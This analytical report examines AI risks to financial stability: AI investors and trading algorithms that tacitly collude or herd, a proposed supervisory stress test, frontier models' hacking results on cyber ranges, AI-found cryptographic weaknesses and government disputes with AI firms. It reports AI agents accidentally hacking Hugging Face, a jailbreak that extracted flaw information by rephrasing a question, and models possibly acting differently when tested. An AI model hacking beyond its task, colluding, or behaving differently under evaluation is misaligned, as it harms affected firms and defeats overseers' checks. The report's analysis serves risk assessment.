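Copies of one model do not always make the same choice. In *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave 30 AI investors shares in a fund. Each could redeem its shares for a fixed sum or keep them for a return that depended on the fund's performance and on how many others redeemed. At a performance of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, keeping the shares paid more as long as fewer than 20 others redeemed.

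One group consisted of copies of DeepSeek's R1 with identical instructions. When performance was clearly good or bad, the copies all made the same choice. In the middle range, where the best choice depended on what the others did, they split because some expected the rest to stay and others planned for the worst. Even though Anand and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero, tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change its reasoning.

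A second group of investors used Q-learning, in which an algorithm tries different actions, estimates what each one pays, and increasingly repeats the best. These investors did act together, and once the fund could default they redeemed far too often. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1.6. After each attempt, the algorithm's new estimate is 90% of its old one plus 10% of the latest result. Five defaults in a row lower its estimate for staying from 1.6 to 0.94. It then redeems almost every time, so it seldom sees the results that would correct its estimate.

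### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Q-learning traders can also learn to avoid competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which two traders know what an asset is worth. Heavy trading by either one moves the price and reveals what both know. They earn more if both trade lightly, but each could gain by trading more than the other. The algorithms could not communicate, yet their average profit over 1,000 simulations was between the competitive profit and that of a perfect cartel at every level of random trading by other investors.

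The algorithms reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could tell from the price whether someone had traded heavily. They learned to respond by trading heavily themselves, which wiped out the gain from cheating. When there was a lot of random trading, they could not detect cheating, but heavy trading sometimes lost money through bad luck, and they gave it up before learning that it was profitable on average. The same learning flaw made the fund investors redeem too often.

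Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues describe profits "without agreement, communication, or intent". This matters for the law but less for financial stability, because other investors face less liquid markets and less informative prices whatever the behaviour is called. A better reason for caution about the result is that the simulated market was simple. Both traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier. They also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to reach stable behaviour, in a market whose rules never changed. Collusion of this kind is unlikely to start a crisis, but a less liquid market would make forced selling by indebted investors more damaging.

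### Models that herd less than people

Herding means ignoring one's own information to follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave four language models a trading experiment that 32 finance professionals had completed for a 2009 study. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader saw the earlier trades and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. In a version where following the crowd could be profitable, the models acted on their own signal in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never herded, while the professionals did so in about 6% of decisions.

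The models were partly ignoring useful evidence. In one round, after four purchases and one sale had brought the price to 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 30 if its own signal was bad. The correct estimate, given the earlier trades, was 83. The models herded in 47% of decisions when Hansen and Lee told them under what conditions herding would be profitable. A trading firm seeking to maximise profit might well give similar guidance.

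Results from other market experiments differ on how calm AI traders are. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports prices close to the asset's true value and weaker bubbles than people produce. But in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) found departures from rationality similar to people's, and *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market of language models will produce a bubble.

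Even if models herd less, they could still act alike. Hansen and Lee gave their traders different signals, but in a crisis most firms read the same news. If every trader in their experiment had received the same bad signal at the same prices, at least 97% of the models' decisions would have been to sell, compared with 51% to 83% of the professionals'. The models would have acted more uniformly because they were less influenced by other traders.

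In a variation on the experiment, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the other three models made no such errors. If all traders in a market had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of them would have made the wrong decision, compared with a quarter of traders in a market split evenly among the four models.

### A common-scenario test

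An authority could look for such reactions before a crisis. Danielsson proposes direct links through which an authority's AI could ask firms' systems how they would respond to a shock. A test along these lines might have five steps:

1. The authority lists which models firms use, for which decisions, and what each system may do without approval.
2. It writes one scenario, such as a 30% fall in AI shares and the failure of a large private credit fund. Each firm adds its own holdings and debts.
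3. Each firm runs its complete system about 100 times, in a copy that cannot place real orders. Some runs change details that should not matter, such as wording or colours.
4. The authority works out how far the resulting sales would move prices, then runs another round at the new prices.
5. It repeats the exercise with a mixture of models in place of the shared one.

The last step is necessary because firms with the same losses may have good reason to act alike, and the mixture shows how much they would do so even without using the same model.

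A measure that the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny devised in 1992 can summarise the results:

H = |p − q| − c

Here p is the share of trading firms that buy, q is the usual share, and c is the average gap between them that chance alone would produce. Suppose 20 firms trade and half normally buy, which makes c about 0.09. If 18 sell in the scenario, H is 0.40 − 0.09, or 0.31. If only 13 sell when the firms use a mixture of models, H falls to 0.06, so most of the agreement came from the shared model. The authority also needs to know how much each firm sells. At $2 billion of shares each, the five extra sellers under the shared model add $10 billion of sales, and the effect might range from trivial to ruinous depending on the market.

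*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that had applied such measures to live trading. The authority should also avoid using the firms' own model to write the scenario or judge the answers. Danielsson warns that supervisors are likely to adopt the same few models as the firms, and would then share the firms' blind spots and mistake agreement for evidence.

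### What the test would miss

Human overrides could change the result in either direction. A treasurer might cancel a sale that the model recommends, or panic and sell when it recommends waiting. If a decision takes seconds, staff may have no time to intervene. An authority could put the firms' staff through the same scenario, although people tend to be braver in an exercise than when their jobs are at stake.

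Differences in instructions matter just as much. One bank might tell a model to raise cash at any price, while another tells the same model never to sell more than 5% of its holdings in a day. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that the effects on the financial system depend less on what models can do than on how firms build them into their work. The third step therefore tests complete systems, since testing the models alone would reveal little.

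The results would also go out of date whenever a laboratory updated its model or a bank rewrote the instructions it gives to the model. Hedge funds outside the authority's reach might refuse to take part, and a model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested. The scenarios could not include crises that nobody had imagined. A low score would therefore offer little reassurance, though a high one would still be a good reason to investigate.

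### How far firms let AI decide

Most financial firms still leave the final decision to people. Danielsson judged in December 2025 that in many areas AI assisted while humans decided, but that firms were moving towards systems that act under human supervision. The most useful public figures are older and come from a survey of 118 UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. In that survey, 75% of firms used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so the fully autonomous share could now be much higher.

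Trading is more automated than lending. Much of it follows fixed rules that people wrote, but some uses systems that learn. For example, US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. According to Danielsson, the treasuries that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banks. Treasuries are a sensible place to begin testing, because a treasury's decision to withdraw money immediately affects other banks.

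Firms promise to leave a human in charge, but Danielsson doubts they will if automation saves enough money. A monoculture can also arise without full automation. Fu and colleagues note that Ant Group's AI adviser recommends investments to tens of millions of Alipay users in China. Even if each customer makes the final choice, many could receive the same advice on the same day.

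## Judging what AI hacking and code-breaking ability means for finance and infrastructure

Banks that run the same software share its security flaws, so an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it against many banks at once. Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to take skilled people weeks or months, but AI models can now do much of this work in hours. To judge the danger, an analyst needs to know how well the models perform against realistic networks, and what else would have to go wrong after a break-in for the financial system to suffer.

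### What the models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can take over simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. Its hardest range is Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review and nobody had planted a way in, so a model had to find one.

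OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and its median run cost $168.

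The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might have spotted and cut off the intruder within five hours, though in the cases the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days.

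Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and all the attempts were made on a single network. But an attack that works about four times in five and costs less than $200 is cheap enough to try on thousands of companies.

AI hacking ability has improved very quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's smaller, weakly defended range. It completed the 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. The next models exceeded that trend.

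The best-protected targets have resisted AI hacking for longer. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, gave GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

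Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI believes its December results support this rating for both Astra models.

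Models have also broken into a real company by accident. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

### How a break-in becomes a systemic event

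Most cyberattacks harm one firm and its customers. An attack threatens the financial system only if it gets through four steps:

1. The attacker exploits a weakness that many firms share, in common software or at a supplier they all use.
2. The attack interrupts a service that the economy needs, such as payments.
3. Firms cannot switch to a substitute before customers run short of money or goods.
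4. People lose confidence in firms that the attack hasn't touched, and withdraw their money.

Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) similarly suggests that attacks would cause a systemic flight of funds only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a widely used supplier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers break into ten shared suppliers a year, and that only one case in ten gets past each of the three later steps. A systemic event then happens about once a century. If AI makes break-ins ten times as common and makes each one twice as likely to interrupt a critical service, the rate rises to once in five years. In this example, AI mainly affects the first two steps. Banks and authorities can still influence the other two by keeping substitutes ready and quickly telling the public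 what has happened.

In 2025 the economists Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft published a study of a real cyberattack on a technology company that served US banks. The company's customers could not send payments normally, so other banks received less money than they expected. Banks with enough reserves could wait for the money, and others borrowed. The attack got through the first two steps but stopped at the third because banks could get cash elsewhere.

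An attack on infrastructure can cause wider disruption without spreading to banks. In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. Lorries and ships could replace only part of the supply, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The criminals caused this disruption without controlling the pipeline itself. A model that can take over an ordinary office network, as in AISI's test, could cause the same kind of disruption.

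Banco de España cites research that links cyberattacks on small banks with deposit outflows. Deposit insurance is less reassuring in these cases than in an ordinary bank run, because it pays out when a bank fails. A customer whose bank is solvent but offline still can't buy food, so even insured depositors have a reason to move some money to a second bank. These transfers do little harm to the system if the money goes to banks that are working normally, but they can ruin the bank that loses it.

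### The European warning and the ECB's letter to banks

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) adopted a warning on these risks on 25 June 2026 and published it on 7 July. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026) reports that the ESRB's board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defences eventually, but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. Cyprus Mail reports that the ESRB thought the most serious incidents could cause bank runs or wider market instability.

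An accompanying note, ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), contains three hypothetical scenarios.

| Scenario | Attackers and targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of trust | Criminal groups steal from smaller banks, non-banks and crypto firms | One bank has to be wound up or rescued, some crypto firms go bankrupt, and depositors move to larger banks |
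| Espionage | Highly capable states hide inside large banks and public authorities | Services keep running, but EU banks lose business to foreign rivals that know their plans |
| Coordinated disruption | A state with a stolen or leaked model attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems together, and spreads false information | Severe, system-wide damage |

Only the last scenario clearly stops the financial system from working, and it requires several failures at once. In it, intelligence agencies expect the attacker to strike military and energy targets instead, EU institutions have no comparable model, and the backup arrangements for payments cannot cope. The attacker then leaks the model so that criminals can join the attack. ESRB staff intended the scenarios to aid discussion and attached no probabilities to them, so the scenarios are not evidence that such an attack is likely. They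 are still useful for finding assumptions to check, such as whether a payment system's backup runs the same software as the main system.

The ECB wrote to the heads of the largest euro area banks on the day the ESRB published its warning. According to Regulation Tomorrow, each bank had to assess the threat without delay and send its supervisors an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and dates. The ECB planned to discuss each plan with the bank and compare them all for common weaknesses. According to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*, the ECB wanted banks to first protect internet-facing systems and other exposed technology, including outside suppliers' software. The ECB also told banks to repair flaws faster, replace ageing technology and improve their recovery plans. To free up staff, it postponed its yearly questionnaire on banks' technology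 from September to February 2027.

The letter was a sensible response, but it reached only banks. The ECB cannot order a volunteer who maintains free software to fix a flaw, even if half the banks in Europe use the program. ESRB staff acknowledge that no existing framework fully deals with the risk, and that banks cannot fully deal with it individually when the weakness is in something they share.

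Other authorities held similar views. In May the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said frontier models' hacking abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reports that in November Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, called AI-amplified cyber threats the biggest immediate concern for global finance.

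### The race between finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders have long relied on attackers being slow. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software company privately and gives it time, often up to 90 days, to write a fix, or patch. Once the patch is out, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Building a working attack from it used to take weeks, which gave firms time to install the patch. ESRB staff write that current AI models reportedly do it in much less than a day.

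A firm's exposure after a patch appears is

exposure = max(0, I − A)

where I is the time the firm takes to install the patch and A is the time attackers take to build an attack from it. A bank that tests every patch for 14 days is safe if attackers need 21. If they need half a day, the bank is exposed for 13 and a half days, although it works exactly as fast as before. If attackers find the flaw before the software company does, there is no patch to install, and the bank must rely on spotting the intruder.

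The number of flaws matters too. Banks normally rank flaws by severity and fix the worst first. A team that can assess 50 flaws a week keeps up if 40 arrive. If AI raises the number arriving to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a week and passes 1,500 within a year. The team would put off most of the minor flaws, but models are good at combining several minor flaws into one serious attack. Ranking each flaw separately therefore becomes less reliable just as the bank has to rely on it more.

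### How hurried repairs cause outages

A bank could shorten its exposure by testing patches less, but a faulty patch can cause an outage. Suppose a bank installs 200 urgent patches a year. If it tests each for two weeks, one in 1,000 causes an outage, so the bank has one outage every five years on average. If it tests each for only a few hours, one in 100 causes an outage, so the bank has two a year. Faster patching may still be worthwhile if the outages last an hour and the delay would let a thief into the payment system. But if other banks install the same faulty patch on the same night, they all stop together, as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. The ESRB therefore counts accidental outages among the drawbacks of faster patching.

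Failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 made this a public concern. Outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

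The NSA's outage is the exception, because the US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That is one official's explanation of one case, and it would be a mistake to extend it to the grounded flights or to JPMorgan. Large organisations often have outages, and several can fall in one week by chance. To find out whether hurried patching is making outages more common, an analyst can compare the number that followed a patch in 2026 with the number in earlier years.

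### Who can use the strongest models

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected companies and governments use their best hacking models first, to find and fix flaws. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

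The head start was uneven. Most of the first organisations with access were American, and when the ECB demanded plans in July, US export controls had shut euro area banks out of Mythos. Those banks still benefited, because a repair Microsoft makes to Windows protects every customer who installs it. But a bank's own programs, and the connections between them, may contain flaws that no outside company will look for. Large banks can pay specialists to search for these flaws, while a small bank may have few specialists and many security costs that are as high as a large bank's.

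The best evidence on how long a head start lasts is *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026), a study the ECB published on 16 November. In its main comparison, as summarised in EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after Mythos's April release, but only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests. Many of the Chinese models are cheap, and users can download and modify them. Once someone has a copy, the developer cannot cut off access or insist on safeguards.

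A web browser can be patched within four months, but a bank needs longer than that to replace a thirty-year-old accounting system. ECB staff concluded that attackers may have the advantage in the near term, because they can use cheap models freely while defenders pay for better ones and need approval for changes. The study's comparison of models is much stronger evidence for this conclusion than its count of attacks, which gives only weak support. The count comes from a public database that omits many for-profit ransomware attacks, and the database's compilers widened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase.

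### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. The proof is a digital signature, which the bank's computers check to confirm, for example, that a payment instruction came from the customer or that a software update came from its maker. Both uses depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has chosen new methods, called post-quantum cryptography, that are based on different mathematical problems.

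By the summer, AI was already finding weaknesses in cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to find a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that the timing was ideal because the world was choosing new cryptographic methods and AI could expose the bad ones before they were adopted.

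The news in early December was more serious, and officials presented it confusingly. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On 2 December the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately because of discoveries AI companies had disclosed to it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from that day. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while in the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

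Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses come from the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

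Officials tried to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official saying the words in its title. The Record reported that Britain's cyber agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a method banks use widely.

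A cipher can have a real weakness and still be safe. Suppose the best known attack needs 2^128 attempts, and an attacker's machine makes 10^18 attempts a second. A discovery that cuts the number to 2^100 would be a great mathematical achievement, but the attack would still take about 40,000 years. At 2^80 attempts, it would take two weeks. Outsiders do not know where the new findings fall between these two cases.

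The two notices of 2 December may be compatible, because secrets differ in how long they matter. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. Data are in danger if

x + y > z

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the owner needs to change its cryptography, and z is how many years attackers need to break the old kind. If a bank must protect customer records for ten years and needs four years to switch, it is safe only if a break is at least 14 years away. A card payment needs protection for a much shorter time. The NSA guards some secrets for decades, so it has to worry about a break that is far off.

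For signatures, x is close to zero, because an attacker gains only by forging one while others still trust the old method. But the damage from a forgery could be much greater. An attacker who forged the signature on a software update could install a program at thousands of banks, whose computers would accept it as genuine. The time a bank needs to switch is therefore the main measure of its risk. In 2025, Britain's cyber agency set a target of finishing the switch by 2035, with the most important systems done by 2031. Banks have cash machines, card terminals and old supplier software to replace, so they will struggle to match the AI companies' timetable.

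Bitcoin fell sharply during the week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. On 5 December Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics that post-quantum methods would replace. Neither company has said whether elliptic curves are affected. Bitcoin is more exposed than a bank if they are broken. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment, reverse a fraudulent one or decide by itself to change its cryptography, whereas Bitcoin's users would have to agree on a new signature method and move their coins, and nobody can reverse a theft.

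The fall hurt owners of Bitcoin and anyone who had lent against it, but their losses were not enough to threaten payments or credit. It also showed that investors can lose confidence and sell before anyone has publicly reported an attack that used the weaknesses. Contradictory official notices probably made the selling worse.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

One reason for optimism is that defenders own the software. A company can give a model all of its code to examine before release, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Defenders can also buy much more computing than most criminals. According to Insurance Journal, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in an open letter in August that AI was already helping defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), describes weekly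 sessions in which staff used frontier models to search public government code for unknown flaws. It also cautions that a high benchmark score may not translate into finding and fixing real flaws. The same caution applies to attackers' scores.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The maker's model finds 90, and the maker repairs them. If an attacker's model is equally good but finds flaws independently, it will find about nine of the ten that remain. If the attacker uses the same model and it finds the same 90, the attacker can't exploit any of them because they have already been repaired. Sharing a model is dangerous when banks use it to decide what to sell, but here it protects them, provided that the defender uses it first.

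If customers have installed only half of the repairs, the attacker with the same model has 45 usable flaws at those customers and needs only one. A better model does not help a defender who cannot install repairs faster. This is the main weakness of the optimistic case, and it is worst in critical infrastructure. A water company may have to stop a treatment plant to update its controls, and the manufacturer of the equipment may no longer exist. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies behind the August letter thought hospitals, water plants and similar organisations had only months to prepare.

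Real attacks have been less alarming than the tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including banks, but had broken into only a few. No cyberattack, with or without AI, has yet caused a banking crisis. In spring 2026 Banco de España found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat and warned against alarmist readings. It argued partly that nobody had fully and independently verified what Mythos could do, but AISI's later results have weakened that argument. It also argued that one isolated attack is not a systemic event, which is still true.

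The ESRB and ECB are probably right that attackers gain first and defenders later, but the timing will differ between organisations. Large software companies and banks that patch within hours may already be safer than they were in 2025. In December, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that Britain's cyber agency was telling organisations to reassess their resilience at once. For a small bank or a water company with equipment it cannot patch, that means finding out how long it could keep serving customers with its main network switched off.

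## Assessing how governments and AI firms depend on each other for security

The US government learned of December's cryptographic weaknesses from two AI companies. Governments also use these companies' models for military work, intelligence analysis and cyber defence, and no government has built a model as capable. The companies need government permission to export their models and chips and, increasingly, to release new models. So a government may cause a crisis by refusing permission, even when investors expect it to help in one.

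### How quickly each side could do without the other

An analyst can add governments to the dependency map, and recent cases give some idea of the timing.

| What a government can do | Example | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who may use a model | US controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hours |
| Restrict chip exports | US licence rule for Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | Immediate; Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
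| Delay or narrow a release | OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Before general release |
| Stop using a supplier | The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude, 2026 | Seven months |

A government can therefore hurt a supplier long before it can do without it.

The US government matters less to the laboratories as a customer than the publicity suggests. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum value of one contract is little more than one day of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The laboratories could lose far more if the government restricted their sales to other customers.

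### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused.

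*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that at that meeting Hegseth threatened to use the Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. A week later he formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", so within eight days he had treated the model as both essential to the military and too risky for it to use.

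The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might change the model or stop it from working. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and officials took this as a warning. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside a designation made under a narrow defence-procurement statute. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

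On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a broader law of 2018. The judges held, by two votes to one, that a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't avoid this by keeping an old version forever. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

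The majority's practical concern is reasonable. Government lawyers had made the related argument that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a military can't plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. However, OpenAI, Google and xAI also retrain their models, which are just as hard to inspect, so switching suppliers ended the disagreement over terms but did not change the technical dependence.

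On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Its technology chief said in June that the move away from Claude was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk, which notes that Lin's ruling did not require the department to keep using it. iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's, says the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems, including Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that sorts and analyses military intelligence.

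The part of the dispute most dangerous to the financial system was a ban that never took effect. The administration first announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors, and Anthropic runs its models on their computers. Applied literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing and left the cloud companies with contracts it could no longer use. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers described a much narrower ban in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for commercial and other non-defence work.

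### The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

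According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the technique had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every company would halt new releases.

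Fortune (2026) cites media reports that the warning came from Amazon, whose researchers had obtained information about software flaws by rephrasing a question. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. A large investor would not normally want the company's best product withdrawn, which makes the warning more credible. But Amazon also develops competing models, so its interests were mixed.

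The government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls altogether. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Fable became available again the next day.

Customers could fall back on an older Claude model or a rival's, so ordinary businesses mostly lost quality rather than service. A bank that had tested its fraud checks only on Fable would have had more difficulty during those few weeks. The legal concerns may outlast the shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could itself breach export rules if its software automatically sent requests from foreign staff to a controlled model. A European bank can't solve this by checking its employees' nationality,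 because nearly all of them are foreign nationals under US law.

Revenue losses are harder to estimate, but daily revenue gives an upper limit. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, or $127 million a day, so the company would have lost about $2.4 billion if every customer had stopped paying for 19 days. If the shutdown cost it a fifth of its sales over that period, a share chosen only for illustration, the loss was about $480 million. Revenue then grew by 47% in the third quarter. In its prospectus, Anthropic listed the shutdown among government actions that could hurt its business and warned that similar ones could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

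Investors barely reacted to the US government's shutdown order. Anthropic was still private, so the only quick signal came from a contract that tracked its expected share price. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reports that the contract fell by 3.7%. Only $8.6 million of positions were open, so the fall is weak evidence of what large investors thought. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its listing by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, because it expected regulators to want the new risk explained. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion in its May funding round.

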